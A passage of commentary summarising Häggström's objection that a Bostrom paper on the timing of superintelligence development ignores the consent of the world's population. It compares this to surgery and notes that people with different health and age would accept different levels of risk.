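His most serious complaint is that the paper doesn't mention consent. A patient agrees to surgery, and Häggström thinks the developers of superintelligence should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. When Kulveit made a similar point, Bostrom answered that one can work out the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. That is true, but a surgeon who accepted a 50% risk of death for a patient without consent would be committing a crime, even if the calculation was correct. Patients can also choose when to have surgery, whereas everyone would share one launch date. In the model, a healthy 20-year-old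 would want to wait until the risk was about 1%, and a person with 15 years left in poor health would accept 39%, so a majority vote would have to overrule at least one of them.
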